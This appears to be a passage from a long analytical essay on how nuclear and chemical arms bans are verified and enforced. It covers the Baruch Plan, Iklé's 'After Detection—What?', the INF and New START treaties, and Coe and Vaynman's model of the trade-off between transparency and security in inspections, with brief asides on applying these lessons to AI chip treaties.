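Schelling lists the political scientist Charles Glaser among the few writers who had openly questioned the goal of eliminating nuclear weapons. Glaser writes about the danger that a few hidden warheads pose as arsenals approach zero, a problem specialists call the instability of small numbers. Before disarming completely, each state would need to be confident that its rival had hidden nothing and wouldn't beat it in a race to rebuild.

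The first kind of confidence is hard to get. The physicist Steve Fetter estimated in 1996 that states could be uncertain by about 5% about their own production of fissile material. That margin was enough for about 5,000 weapons for the United States and Russia, about 100 for Britain, France or China, and about 5 for Israel or India. Outsiders would know less. South Africa is the encouraging case. It dismantled six devices and the parts of a seventh before it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and by September 1993 international inspectors had accepted its account of its material and facilities as complete. But its programme was very small, and its government wanted the inspectors to succeed.

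Schelling is even more pessimistic. He writes that the plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator, and he thinks only the fear of a whistle-blower could make a government doubt that it could hide it. He expects responsible governments to hide some and to assume that others have done the same. Some supporters of abolition see this as an advantage, since a state that suspects its rival of hiding weapons will hesitate to break out of the agreement. But the suspicion could just as easily persuade a worried state to do so, and few governments would want to rely on a rival's caution.

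Glaser also argues that if two powers trusted each other enough to live with these risks, they would be in little danger of fighting a nuclear war even with their weapons, so disarming would gain them little. Without that trust, they wouldn't disarm. He prefers arsenals that are small but not zero, where a few hidden warheads matter much less. His argument about trust is a good one, but it applies only to deliberate war. Schell's case depended heavily on the risk of accidents, which a faulty computer could cause even between friendly governments.

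Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, answers Schelling by denying that a few nuclear weapons would be worth racing for. Following the writer Ward Wilson, he argues that destroying cities has never won a war. The American Civil War, for example, ended when the Union had surrounded the Confederate armies, not when Sherman burned Atlanta. He says the great powers would already have accepted this view, or they would never have agreed to disarm. They would also have arranged a swift conventional response to any violation. He thinks only the United States and Russia could conceivably hide enough material to stay close to a weapon.

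Most of this depends on today's beliefs lasting. Leaders who sign a treaty may think nuclear weapons useless, but their successors may disagree, especially if they are losing a war. The point about city-bombing also undermines Schell's own argument. If a few bombs gain a violator nothing, then a rival's ability to build a few bombs doesn't threaten the violator much either, and something else has to hold the treaty together. Fetter's figures also suggest that medium-sized nuclear powers could fail to account for a good deal of material, although missing material has not necessarily been hidden.

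Schelling bases his own alternative on past experience. When he wrote, more than 63 years had passed without the use of a nuclear weapon in war, and he didn't want to give that up for a world in which rearming could preoccupy every former nuclear state. Harald Müller criticises him for assuming that lessons from the past will carry over to future situations without trouble. The criticism is fair, but it does little to support abolition, because there is no experience of a world that has given up thousands of warheads and kept the factories.

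### Making the rebuilding capacity safe

The rearmament objection is strongest when a few bombs could destroy everything a rival needs to rebuild. The natural reply is to spread that capacity out and protect it. If a rival has 20 factories in different places instead of 3, a cheat with 5 bombs would leave 15 that can still supply a response. Schelling recalls that the United States protected its Minuteman missiles in a similar way, spacing them out so that no single enemy weapon could destroy more than one.

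Protecting the factories also weakens the incentive to race. In the example above, a state that waited while its rival raced got 0. Suppose protection raises that to 0.8, because a state that starts late can still recover most of its position. Racing is then better only if the chance that the rival will race is above about 71%, up from 33%. The threshold would probably be even higher, since protection would also make a head start worth less to the winner.

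Schelling points out, in connection with stored warheads, that inspectors have to know where a site is to check it, and once they know, the other side knows where to aim. A state that is more open about its rebuilding capacity therefore gives its rival a better list of targets. Burying the sites deep would help. Having so many that the list was useless would also help, but 20 factories are harder to inspect than 3, and each additional one gives a cheat another place to work unobserved.

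The capacity to rebuild must also be roughly equal on both sides. In the formula, if the cheat can build in 20 days and its rival needs 30, a detection time of 10 days gives the cheat a monopoly of 20 days, instead of the 10 it would have if both needed 20. The balance can also shift after signing, because a country that expands its nuclear power industry can make bombs faster without breaking any promise. The parties would have to keep adjusting their civilian industries to each other, which would be hard for states that still regard each other as rivals.

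Schell's plan put disarmament first, followed by defences to protect against small hidden arsenals. He was writing a year after President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile defence plan that critics called Star Wars. Wieseltier considered both men dreamers, but he gave Schell credit for putting disarmament before defences, which spared him many of the technical and strategic objections to Reagan's version.

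The arithmetic supports him. If defences stop 80% of warheads, an attack with 10,000 gets 2,000 through and destroys the country. An attack with 10 hidden warheads gets an average of 2 through, which is still a catastrophe, and the chance that none arrives is only about 11% if each interception is independent. But a country that cheats has to hide 50 warheads to expect 10 to get through, and a larger stockpile is harder to conceal. A ban also prohibits adding warheads to overcome a new shield, which countries with large arsenals can otherwise do. Wieseltier reports that the Americans did so after the Soviet Union moved towards missile defences around 1970, by putting several warheads on a single missile.

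But defences also help a country that cheats. If it can stop 80% of its rival's weapons, the rival has to build five times as many to pose the same threat, so the cheat's monopoly effectively lasts longer. Missile defences also can't stop a bomb in a ship's hold. Defences would therefore have to be as evenly matched as the factories, and they may be even harder to compare.

### When the violator is a great power

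The debate revived in 2008, when George Perkovich and James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published a paper on how states could safely eliminate all nuclear weapons. They reissued it with responses from experts in thirteen countries as *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons* (Perkovich, Acton and colleagues, 2009). They noted that no nuclear-weapon state had a single employee working full time on what it would take to dismantle all its weapons in a way others could verify.

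In the paper, Perkovich and Acton start with familiar measures, such as deeper cuts by the United States and Russia and taking weapons off alert. They then discuss inspection, enforcement and the possible role of "virtual" arsenals, meaning a retained capacity to rebuild. They also consider what particular countries would want in return. India, for instance, might demand a permanent seat on the United Nations Security Council with a veto, because it would be unlikely to accept enforcement by five former nuclear powers if they had vetoes and it did not. They thought abolition was still too far off for governments to commit to it.

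In *The Power of Abolition*, one of the responses, Schell praised the paper's detail but noted that it didn't consider what would happen if a great power broke the agreement. If the violator were Russia, he wrote, neither the United States nor anyone else could stop it except by returning to nuclear weapons. Here Schell again relied on the mechanism he described in 1984, but he also conceded its limits. The ability to rebuild can deny a great power the benefits of cheating, but it can't force that power to comply. Bollfrass's swift conventional response would be useful against a small state but probably reckless against Russia, which would have at least a few nuclear weapons by the time conventional forces arrived.

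Schell also objected to the order of Perkovich and Acton's argument, which made progress depend on resolving crises over North Korea and Iran and removing threats to Israel's existence. He thought such obstacles would turn into preconditions that nobody could meet. He wanted governments to commit to abolition first, as the planners of D-Day had committed to a landing, and then deal with each obstacle as it came. In their closing essay, Perkovich and Acton report that other critics had accused them of the opposite fault, saying their belief in abolition made them overlook its infeasibility.

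His confidence came from a view of power that he had developed since 1984. *The Gift of Time* (1998) collected interviews with former officials and others who saw the end of the Cold War as an opportunity to abolish nuclear weapons. In *The Unconquerable World* (2003), he distinguished coercive power, which rests on force, from cooperative power, which people create by willingly acting together, and argued that cooperative power could often defeat coercive power. In the 2009 essay, he applied this idea to states. If all the nuclear powers had staked their own security on abolition, he wrote, they would put moral, political, economic and even military pressure on any holdout. He found it "unimaginable" that Russia and China would let Iran build nuclear weapons while giving up their own.

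That is plausible for Iran, though no past case supports the prediction. It helps much less with Schell's own example, because a united front against Russia would lack one of the members it most needs. The remaining members would have to rely on their ability to rebuild, which is hard to reconcile with Schell's other proposals in the essay. He wanted further steps "below zero" after the last warhead had gone, and finally a law that made mere possession of a nuclear weapon a crime against humanity. If going below zero means closing factories and dispersing stocks of material, it would give other states more warning of a new programme but slow their response to a hidden one. Unless the law made an exception, a state that rebuilt its arsenal in response to a Russian breakout would be committing the same crime as Russia.

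## The Baruch Plan of 1946: international ownership and punishment without a veto

In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, American advisers proposed a forerunner of Schell's 1984 idea that rivals could protect a nuclear ban by keeping the ability to rebuild. They wanted to put the dangerous factories under international ownership and spread them among countries, so that no country could gain much by seizing the ones on its own soil. Three months later, the American delegate to the United Nations added punishment for violators to the plan, and the Soviet Union rejected it.

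### Ownership in place of inspection

In January 1946 the American Secretary of State asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study the control of atomic energy. The committee appointed five consultants, among them the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, with the public administrator David Lilienthal as chairman. Their work, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), became famous as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. The consultants first considered and unanimously rejected the obvious plan, in which countries promise not to build bombs and inspectors check that they don't.

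The consultants called rivalry between nations "the heart of the difficulty". Peaceful and military work follow much of the same path, so every country that developed atomic energy for itself would also move closer to a bomb. Its rivals would suspect it of planning to build one, which would give them a reason to start secret programmes of their own. The consultants doubted that inspectors could control this rivalry. A reactor that produces power can also produce plutonium, so an inspector has to judge what its owner means to do with it. They cited an estimate that a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, and they expected so many foreigners questioning people of every rank to cause serious friction. They also thought good engineers wouldn't want a job that was all policing. They considered these human problems even more important than the technical ones, such as the risk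 that inspectors who never built anything wouldn't recognise a new kind of plant.

The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the refineries, the enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium, and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries could run small research reactors under licence, and later power reactors fuelled with "denatured" material, which needed further processing before it would readily explode. They thought a country would need two or three years to turn the fuel from one such power reactor into a few bombs.

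International ownership makes inspection easier because nobody has to prove intent. If countries may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors must follow the ore wherever it goes, but if only the Authority may mine it, any other mine is a violation as soon as it opens. Secret mines and plants were still possible, but Barnard and colleagues thought the whole effort from mine to bomb was too vast to hide. They added that the great size of enrichment plants was "not a law of nature", and the gas centrifuges that countries use today do fit into much smaller buildings.

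### Plants in every country

Barnard and colleagues acknowledged that the Authority couldn't stop a government from seizing the plants on its own territory, and they expected any United Nations guard to be little more than a token. They relied instead on spreading the Authority's plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, other countries would have similar facilities within their own borders and could respond in kind.

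A cheat's monopoly lasts for the detection time plus the rival's building time, minus the cheat's own building time. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the United Nations, estimated that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb in 12 months, while one starting from nothing might need several years. We can take "several" to mean four and assume that others would notice the seizure at once, because the country would have to throw out the Authority's staff. If all the plants were in that country, its monopoly would last 0 + 48 − 12 = 36 months. If its rivals had plants too, it would last 0 + 12 − 12 = 0 months.

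States would give up their bombs and their legal control over the capacity to make them, but that capacity would stay within reach, and they would keep their armies. This arrangement is weaponless deterrence, nearly forty years before *The Abolition* described it. The consultants wrote of the United States taking over the facilities on its soil to prepare for atomic war if the plan broke down.

The plants that create the balance also shorten everyone's route to a bomb, from several years to about one. Secret preparations could shorten it further and give the first country to seize plants a head start. A country with no plants would have nothing to respond with. The balance also works only if each country can hold on to its own plants. In 1946 the Soviet army might have overrun any plant in Germany within weeks, so a conventional war could have decided which countries were able to build nuclear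 weapons.

The transition was another problem. The Authority would begin with raw materials, then take over the production plants, and deal with weapons last. The United States would release its secrets in steps. Acheson's committee estimated that the first release, which other governments would need just to discuss the plan, might shorten a well-equipped country's five-year bomb programme by up to a year. Neither the committee nor the consultants set a date for the United States to stop making bombs. Barnard and colleagues reassured American readers that if the plan failed partway, the United States would still have its plants and be in a favourable position, which probably would not have reassured Soviet readers.

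### What Baruch added

President Truman chose Baruch, an elderly financier who had advised several presidents, to present the plan. On 14 June 1946 Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*, kept the Authority and the spread of plants but put punishment at the centre. He listed five offences:

- possessing or using an atomic bomb;
- possessing or separating material fit for a bomb;
- seizing the Authority's property;
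- deliberately interfering with its work;
- running dangerous projects without its licence.

The parties would agree the penalties in advance, and the penalties would follow as quickly and surely as possible.

This conflicted with the United Nations Charter, under which each of the five permanent members of the Security Council (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could veto punishment. Baruch wanted no veto "to protect those who violate their solemn agreements" on atomic energy. He argued that the Council couldn't spend months debating what to do if a country could build a bomb within a year of a seizure.

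Baruch did not say what the penalties should be or whose troops would impose them. He suggested that the United Nations could hold individuals responsible, as the Allies were then doing at Nuremberg. But Germany had already been defeated when the Nuremberg defendants were tried, while a state that had just seized a plutonium plant would still have its army. Baruch seems to have sensed that the problem was larger than atomic bombs, because he said that before a country gave up a winning weapon, it would need a guarantee against other weapons and perhaps against war itself. This is close to Schell's 1982 case for a world political system.

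Baruch's speech made clear that the United States would not stop making bombs, dispose of those it had or hand over its full know-how until a control system was working and the parties had set the punishments for violations.

### Who goes first

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the reverse. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, relayed Soviet press reports that Gromyko wanted an agreement to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. Gromyko's draft gave countries three months to destroy the stocks. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, which would not address violations ordered by its own government. Countries would agree on international controls later.

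SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, describes this as the first important disarmament dispute between the two powers, and says it was about how controls related to the goal of eliminating the weapons, not about how much inspection there should be. Whether controls or disarmament came first, one side would be exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would open its territory and surrender its uranium while the United States still had bombs, which it might then refuse to give up. Under Gromyko's, the United States would destroy its bombs, and the Soviet Union could then drag out the talks on inspection while its scientists finished a bomb.

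Disarming before inspections began, as Gromyko proposed, was less risky for the United States than it sounds, because the Americans would have kept their plants and trained people. If they could rebuild in 6 months and the Soviet Union needed 36 months for its first bomb, they could rearm in time as long as they discovered the Soviet programme within its first 30 months. Without inspectors, they might discover it only when the bomb was ready, giving the Soviet Union a 6-month monopoly. Washington therefore had good reason to object, but the danger came more from the lack of inspectors than from giving up the bombs.

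The obvious compromise was to trade some bombs for some access in small steps. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes Baruch's plan in roughly those terms, with the American stockpile shrinking in stages as international control advanced. In Baruch's speech, however, the stages apply to information and control over facilities, and the disposal of bombs comes after the control system is working effectively. Under either version, the Soviet Union would have had to accept some control before the United States made any cuts.

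### The vote, and whether any version could have passed

According to Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), Gromyko formally rejected the plan on 24 July. The Authority would have made decisions by majority vote, outside the Security Council's control. The United States could count on a majority, so to Moscow international ownership looked much like ownership by countries friendly to the United States.

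Neither side moved in six months of talks, which Atomic Archive calls "a debate in name only". On 31 December 1946 ten of the twelve members of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union objected that the plan didn't prohibit the bomb, and it was unwilling to give up its veto. The vote had little effect because no treaty could bind the Soviet Union without its signature, and by early 1947 the plan had failed. Later that year the Soviet Union offered a control plan with inspections, but the Americans still agreed with the consultants that inspection wasn't enough while countries owned the plants.

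Historians disagree about how much the American terms mattered. Barton Bernstein, writing in the 1970s, concluded that neither government was prepared to take the risks the other required. If so, a different offer might at least have narrowed the gap. Soviet documents that became available later point to a deeper obstacle. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* shows that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or even desirable. This does not prove that they would have refused every offer.

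The timetable makes it unlikely that the two sides missed a chance to agree. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, a little over three years after Baruch's speech. The American plan would also have taken years to take full effect, so Stalin could expect to have a bomb at about the time the Americans gave theirs up. He had little reason to accept foreign ownership of Soviet uranium in return. Dropping the veto clause would have removed one Soviet objection, but the foreign staff and the years of American monopoly would have remained. An early halt to American bomb production would have been a better test of Soviet intentions, though it probably wouldn't have stopped the Soviet programme.

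### Who punishes a great power?

Baruch's speech was popular in the American press, but Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". Suppose the Soviet Union had seized a plant in 1950 and the Security Council had voted 10 to 1 to punish it. The ten would have had to defeat the Soviet army, or frighten it into giving the plant back, within about a year. Their vote would have been little more than a protest if they couldn't do this, and a veto would not have physically stopped them if they could and were willing to try.

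Removing the veto would still have denied a violator legal cover and made it harder for nervous allies to stay out. But it would also have required the Soviet Union to agree in advance that a majority it expected to be hostile could authorise a war against it. The Spectator (1946) observed that every state would have to surrender sovereign rights to the Authority, and that the Americans were willing to surrender theirs. This was easier for the United States because it expected to win the votes.

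Fred Iklé, an analyst at the American research organisation RAND, later examined the same weakness in all arms control agreements. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), he argued that the risk of detection won't deter a government unless it fears consequences that outweigh what it gains by cheating. He put the point to a wider audience in "After Detection—What?", an article in the January 1961 issue of the magazine Foreign Affairs. He wrote that a violator may find ways to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the reaction.

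According to Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, Iklé had little faith in world opinion as a response to violations, because people forget quickly. He thought that economic and political sanctions would work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and that governments would struggle to keep them up. He also thought the injured country might care more about its other policies than about a violation it could no longer prevent.

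Iklé also doubted that restoring the military balance would be enough. He described the cheat's view of such a response as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Returning to the arms race deters only governments that prefer the ban to the race. In the simple game described earlier, complying gave a government 3, while getting caught cheating returned it to a race worth 1. But if a government values the race as much as the ban, at 3, then cheating gives it 5 if it escapes notice and 3 if it is caught. Cheating is then worth trying unless inspectors are certain to catch it.

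Iklé therefore wanted the injured country to go further and leave the violator worse off than if it had never cheated, mainly by building up its own forces. This requires what he called a "double sacrifice": the injured country must spend more on defence and accept the risk of a fiercer arms race. A potential violator can reasonably wonder whether an injured country would do this. If inspectors catch 90% of violations but injured countries act on only half of those, violators suffer consequences 45% of the time, which is below the 50% minimum in the original game. Perfect inspection would raise the figure only to 50%, while acting on every detected violation would raise it to 90%.

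A great power can lower the chance of a response by being dangerous to punish. Roberts thought in 2001 that enforcement had come to depend on the Security Council, and on whether the major powers cared enough about arms control to cooperate. In one of his cases, the Council created a special commission to make Iraq disarm after it lost the Gulf War in 1991. In another, the United States and Britain set up a three-way process with Russia after revelations about illegal biological weapons work in the former Soviet Union. Nobody could have imposed the Iraqi arrangement on a country with thousands of nuclear warheads, but power doesn't explain all of the difference, because Russia's new president had admitted past violations.

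The main response left against a great power is the one in the Acheson-Lilienthal report, in which the other countries take over the plants on their own territory and deny the violator its advantage. They can do this without a vote or a military victory, but they must act quickly enough, and by Iklé's argument the threat deters only a violator that has something to lose when the ban ends. Drafts of a treaty on advanced AI face the same difficulty, since the most likely violators include the states best able to resist punishment.

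### General disarmament and the arms that remain

Another way to make great powers punishable is to take away their armies. In 1961 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on paper to do that. The American negotiator, John McCloy, had served on Acheson's committee fifteen years earlier. On 20 September he and his Soviet counterpart, Valerian Zorin, sent the General Assembly the United Nations' *Joint Statement of Agreed Principles for Disarmament Negotiations* (1961), usually known as the McCloy-Zorin principles. In the text that the London Nuclear Warfare Tribunal reprints, states would keep only the non-nuclear forces they needed for internal order and their citizens' safety, and would supply manpower for a United Nations peace force.

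The two sides had moved closer since 1946 on how to sequence disarmament and verification. Under an American draft from June, in the Department of State's *Telegram 5919 to certain diplomatic missions*, disarmament was never to harm any state's security, and each stage was to begin only after the parties had carried out and verified the previous one. In July the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told McCloy that he also wanted reductions in stages with matching verification, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Continuation of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961).

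The peace force was meant to provide the means of enforcement that Baruch's plan lacked. Five days after the joint statement, President Kennedy presented an American programme under which the force would grow until no state had the military power to challenge it. Whether that was possible depends on how many armed personnel each state could keep for "internal order". If each country kept three armed police for every thousand people, the Soviet Union, with about 220 million people, would have had 660,000, which could easily have defeated a peace force of half a million.

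The Soviet draft treaty of March 1962 would also have restored the veto in a new form. The commanders of the force would have come in equal numbers from the world's three main groups of states and would have decided by agreement. The Soviet group could therefore have blocked any action against the Soviet Union, and the Western group any action against the United States.

By 18 September 1961, Zorin had accepted the whole American text except for one sentence, according to the Department of State's *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations to the Department*. That sentence would have required verification that the forces states kept did not exceed agreed levels. McCloy left it out of the joint statement and put it in a separate letter. Zorin replied that his government supported control over disarmament but opposed control over armaments, which it regarded as spying.

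Watching a state destroy weapons doesn't show how many it has left. If a state declares 1,000 missiles and destroys 300 in front of inspectors, they know that 300 are gone but not that only 700 remain. If it started with 1,400, it still has 1,100, more than it declared. Its rival can't safely make deep cuts without a count of what remains.

The Soviet Union also had a military reason to object. In 1961 it had far fewer intercontinental missiles than Khrushchev's boasts suggested, and inspectors who counted them would have revealed both how few there were and where to aim. The American outline treaty of April 1962 proposed a compromise. Each country would divide its territory into zones and declare the arms in each, and the other side would choose which zones to inspect, with more of them opening as disarmament went on. If a country hid missiles in one of ten zones, inspecting one zone would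 give a 10% chance of finding them, and inspecting three would give 30%. Those odds are poor by the standard of the simple game, but they would matter less early on, while both sides still had large arsenals. A United Nations disarmament committee considered both governments' proposals in 1962 but never produced a treaty on general disarmament.

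## Missile and chemical weapons treaties: parties that stayed armed

States never carried out the general disarmament that American and Soviet negotiators outlined in 1961, so later treaties on missiles, chemical weapons and germ weapons had to work between states that kept their armies. Some of them worked for decades, which is the best evidence against extending Schell's 1982 argument to treaties. How strong that evidence is depends on why the parties complied.

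### The INF Treaty

In December 1987 Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By the deadline in mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Each side had feared the other's missiles because Soviet SS-20s could reach every capital in Western Europe and American Pershing IIs in West Germany could hit Soviet targets within minutes.

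The parties gave up little else. Before destroying a missile, each could remove and keep its nuclear device and guidance system. Each also kept thousands of longer-range warheads, as well as missiles on ships and aircraft that could reach many of the same targets. A party that cheated would have gained little, and the other could have responded with weapons it already had.

Under the INF Treaty, inspectors counted the missiles and watched their destruction, and for thirteen years they could visit declared sites at short notice. American inspectors also lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. These inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided.

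According to the American government, Russia began testing the 9M729, a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, in about 2008. The treaty allowed countries to test missiles meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher. American officials said that Russia flew the 9M729 more than 500 kilometres from such a launcher, then a shorter distance from a mobile one. They said Russia used these tests, which each looked legal alone, to develop a long-range mobile missile. Russia denied that the missile could fly 500 kilometres, and complained that American launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles. The United States first accused Russia publicly in 2014 and left the treaty in August 2019. Sixteen days later it tested a ground-launched cruise missile of its own.

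If the American account is right, the full response came about eleven years after the first test. NIPP (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, complains that Washington is typically reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The INF case fits that complaint, but the delay did little damage, because a few dozen extra cruise missiles couldn't disarm the United States. The United States had a long time to respond because both sides had kept so many other weapons. Washington also had a reason to leave the treaty that was unrelated to cheating, since China had never joined and had built many missiles of the banned ranges.

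### Why inspection can be too good

The two sides nearly failed to agree on the INF inspections. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States asked for "anytime anywhere" inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into plants that made stealth aircraft and radar. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this problem, the risk that inspections will expose military secrets, explains a large part of the world's failure to limit arms.

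In the model, one state can arm and another watches it. Without a deal, the first state arms, and the second either tolerates this or pays for a response, such as building up its own forces or going to war. Both could save money if the first stayed unarmed and the second rewarded it with better terms in their other disputes. But inspection has to meet two requirements at once.

The first is transparency, meaning that the watching state must be likely enough to catch a secret programme. Suppose a programme succeeds in any given period with probability *λ*, and that if it hasn't yet succeeded, the watching state detects it with probability *τ*. Either way the cheat then loses its reward, *S*. Let *G* be what a newly armed state gains compared with being caught, and *k* the cost of running the programme for one period. If we ignore the small discount for waiting one period, the state complies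 when

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

With *S* = 20, *G* = 100, *k* = 2 and a 10% chance of success per period, the watching state has to detect cheating at least a third of the time. If the chance of success doubles to 20%, that minimum rises to about 88%. Technology that works faster therefore needs much closer inspection. A limit of zero weapons also needs closer inspection than a limit of a hundred.

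The second requirement is security, because inspectors who search a base for banned missiles also learn how to attack it. Suppose that keeping the deal is worth 50 to the inspecting state, while attacking is worth 40 if its inspectors see nothing and 60 if they see everything. If the value of attacking rises steadily with what inspectors see, attacking becomes the better choice once they would catch more than half of all cheating. For the slower technology, any inspection scheme that catches between 33% and 50% of cheating satisfies both sides. For the faster one, inspectors would need to catch 88%, so no scheme works, even though both states would prefer a deal.

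Coe and Vaynman also find that without this trade-off, if inspectors learned only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible. This would be true even if one state could arm quickly and the other could respond only slowly. Perfect inspection would reveal a programme as soon as it began, so the slow state would be no worse off than without a treaty. In an online appendix, they show that their main results also hold when both states can arm.

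That differs from the simple game, in which even certain detection couldn't deter a cheat after the response window had closed, because Coe and Vaynman let the watching state improve its offer until the other side does better by complying. They also assume that the deal itself doesn't slow the watching state's response. A ban that makes honest states scrap their factories does slow it. Weaponless deterrence leaves the factories in place to try to avoid that delay.

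Between the world wars, the naval powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where any spy could see them. They reached no agreement on aircraft, because factories could switch from civilian to military models and only inspectors could have kept track. Britain opposed inspectors because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", and it didn't want France to find out.

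Coe and Vaynman discuss Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to hide weapons work. Anyone who inspected either would learn how to kill him, and the CIA had already placed spies in inspection teams. American officials mostly read his refusals as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman think that if Iraq could have proved it had disarmed without endangering Saddam, it would have accepted inspection and the United States would not have invaded in 2003. The claim about the invasion is doubtful, because the United States also wanted Saddam gone for reasons that even perfect inspection wouldn't have removed.

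Negotiators can sometimes reduce the trade-off, as they did in the second round of INF talks. The United States dropped its demand for access everywhere and proposed permanent monitoring of one factory, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Inspections of AI chips would need a similar device. Soviet political leaders decided that the army's secrecy served more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect the country. They may have reached that view partly because Gorbachev already wanted a treaty, in which case the milder trade-off was as much a result of the desire for a deal as a cause of it.

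### New START and what followed it

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side's long-range nuclear forces. According to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026), each could deploy up to 1,550 warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. Each could have no more than 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not, and could inspect the other up to 18 times a year. Both kept enough weapons to destroy the other many times over, as well as stored warheads that they could load onto existing missiles.

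The New START treaty remained in force after its inspections stopped. The Covid pandemic halted them in 2020, and Russia refused to restart them in 2022, after it invaded Ukraine. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation but said it would stay within the treaty's limits. The United States then withheld some of its own data in return. For the next three years each side had to rely on its own intelligence. Satellites can count missile silos but not the warheads on each missile, which inspectors had been able to check. The remaining restraint depended on each side's belief that it would gain little by exceeding the limits and that the other side could easily match any increase.

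New START expired in February 2026, and by December nothing binding had replaced it. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two governments talked. When the six months were up, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that there was no dialogue. Russia had offered to keep the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the Americans wanted a better agreement that included China. In an interview with the Russian state outlet Sputnik, *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), a Russian envoy instead blamed Washington's readiness to use a "breakaway nuclear capability", by which he probably meant its stored warheads.

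On 19 November 2026 the leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their declaration included no limits, timetable or verification, and Portal Obronny's *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START* reports that President Trump turned down another offer from Putin to respect the old limits. The next day a Russian deputy foreign minister saw no grounds to say that formal talks would begin, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026). A week later Bashinform's *Ушаков* (2026) quoted a Kremlin aide as saying that no three-way consultations had been scheduled yet.

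China's refusal to accept limits fits Coe and Vaynman's model well. China has about 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. Portal Obronny explains that China promises not to use nuclear weapons first and so relies on enough of them surviving an attack, which is easier if nobody knows where they are. If inspection helped an attacker destroy 95% of an arsenal, a country with 5,000 warheads would still have 250, while China would have 30. China therefore faces a much more severe trade-off between transparency and security than the two countries asking it to open up.

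ECFR's *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that all three countries could voluntarily keep to the old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. China is unlikely to exceed 700 anyway, so it might agree, but its agreement would change little.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans an entire class of weapon and has 193 parties. Eight states declared stockpiles totalling about 72,000 tonnes. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checked the destruction of these stockpiles, which ended in July 2023 when the United States destroyed its last munitions. The parties also had to destroy or convert their chemical weapons factories, but they kept their chemical industries and the rest of their military forces.

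The low military value of chemical weapons explains much of this success. Troops with masks and protective suits can survive gas, and a change of wind can blow it back at the attacker. Old chemical shells also leak and cost a lot to guard. The US Congress ordered the destruction of most of the country's stockpile in 1985, more than a decade before the convention took effect. States that had kept gas as a deterrent under the Geneva Protocol gave up that threat and relied on their other weapons.

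The convention's strongest tool is the challenge inspection. Any party can demand an inspection of any site in another party's territory, and the other party has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. To protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, the inspected state may cover equipment and negotiate over which rooms inspectors enter. It can also take up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country to let them inside the site, which is long enough to move a small quantity of nerve agent.

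No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. When Britain accused Russia of using the nerve agent Novichok in Salisbury in 2018, it asked the OPCW to analyse samples instead. A government may fear that inspectors will find nothing and appear to clear a guilty state, or that the accused will demand an inspection in return. The right to request one might still deter cheating, since a cheat can't be sure that nobody will use it. But if states challenged only one violation in ten, and inspectors found proof eight times out of ten, a cheat would face an 8% chance of getting caught this way.

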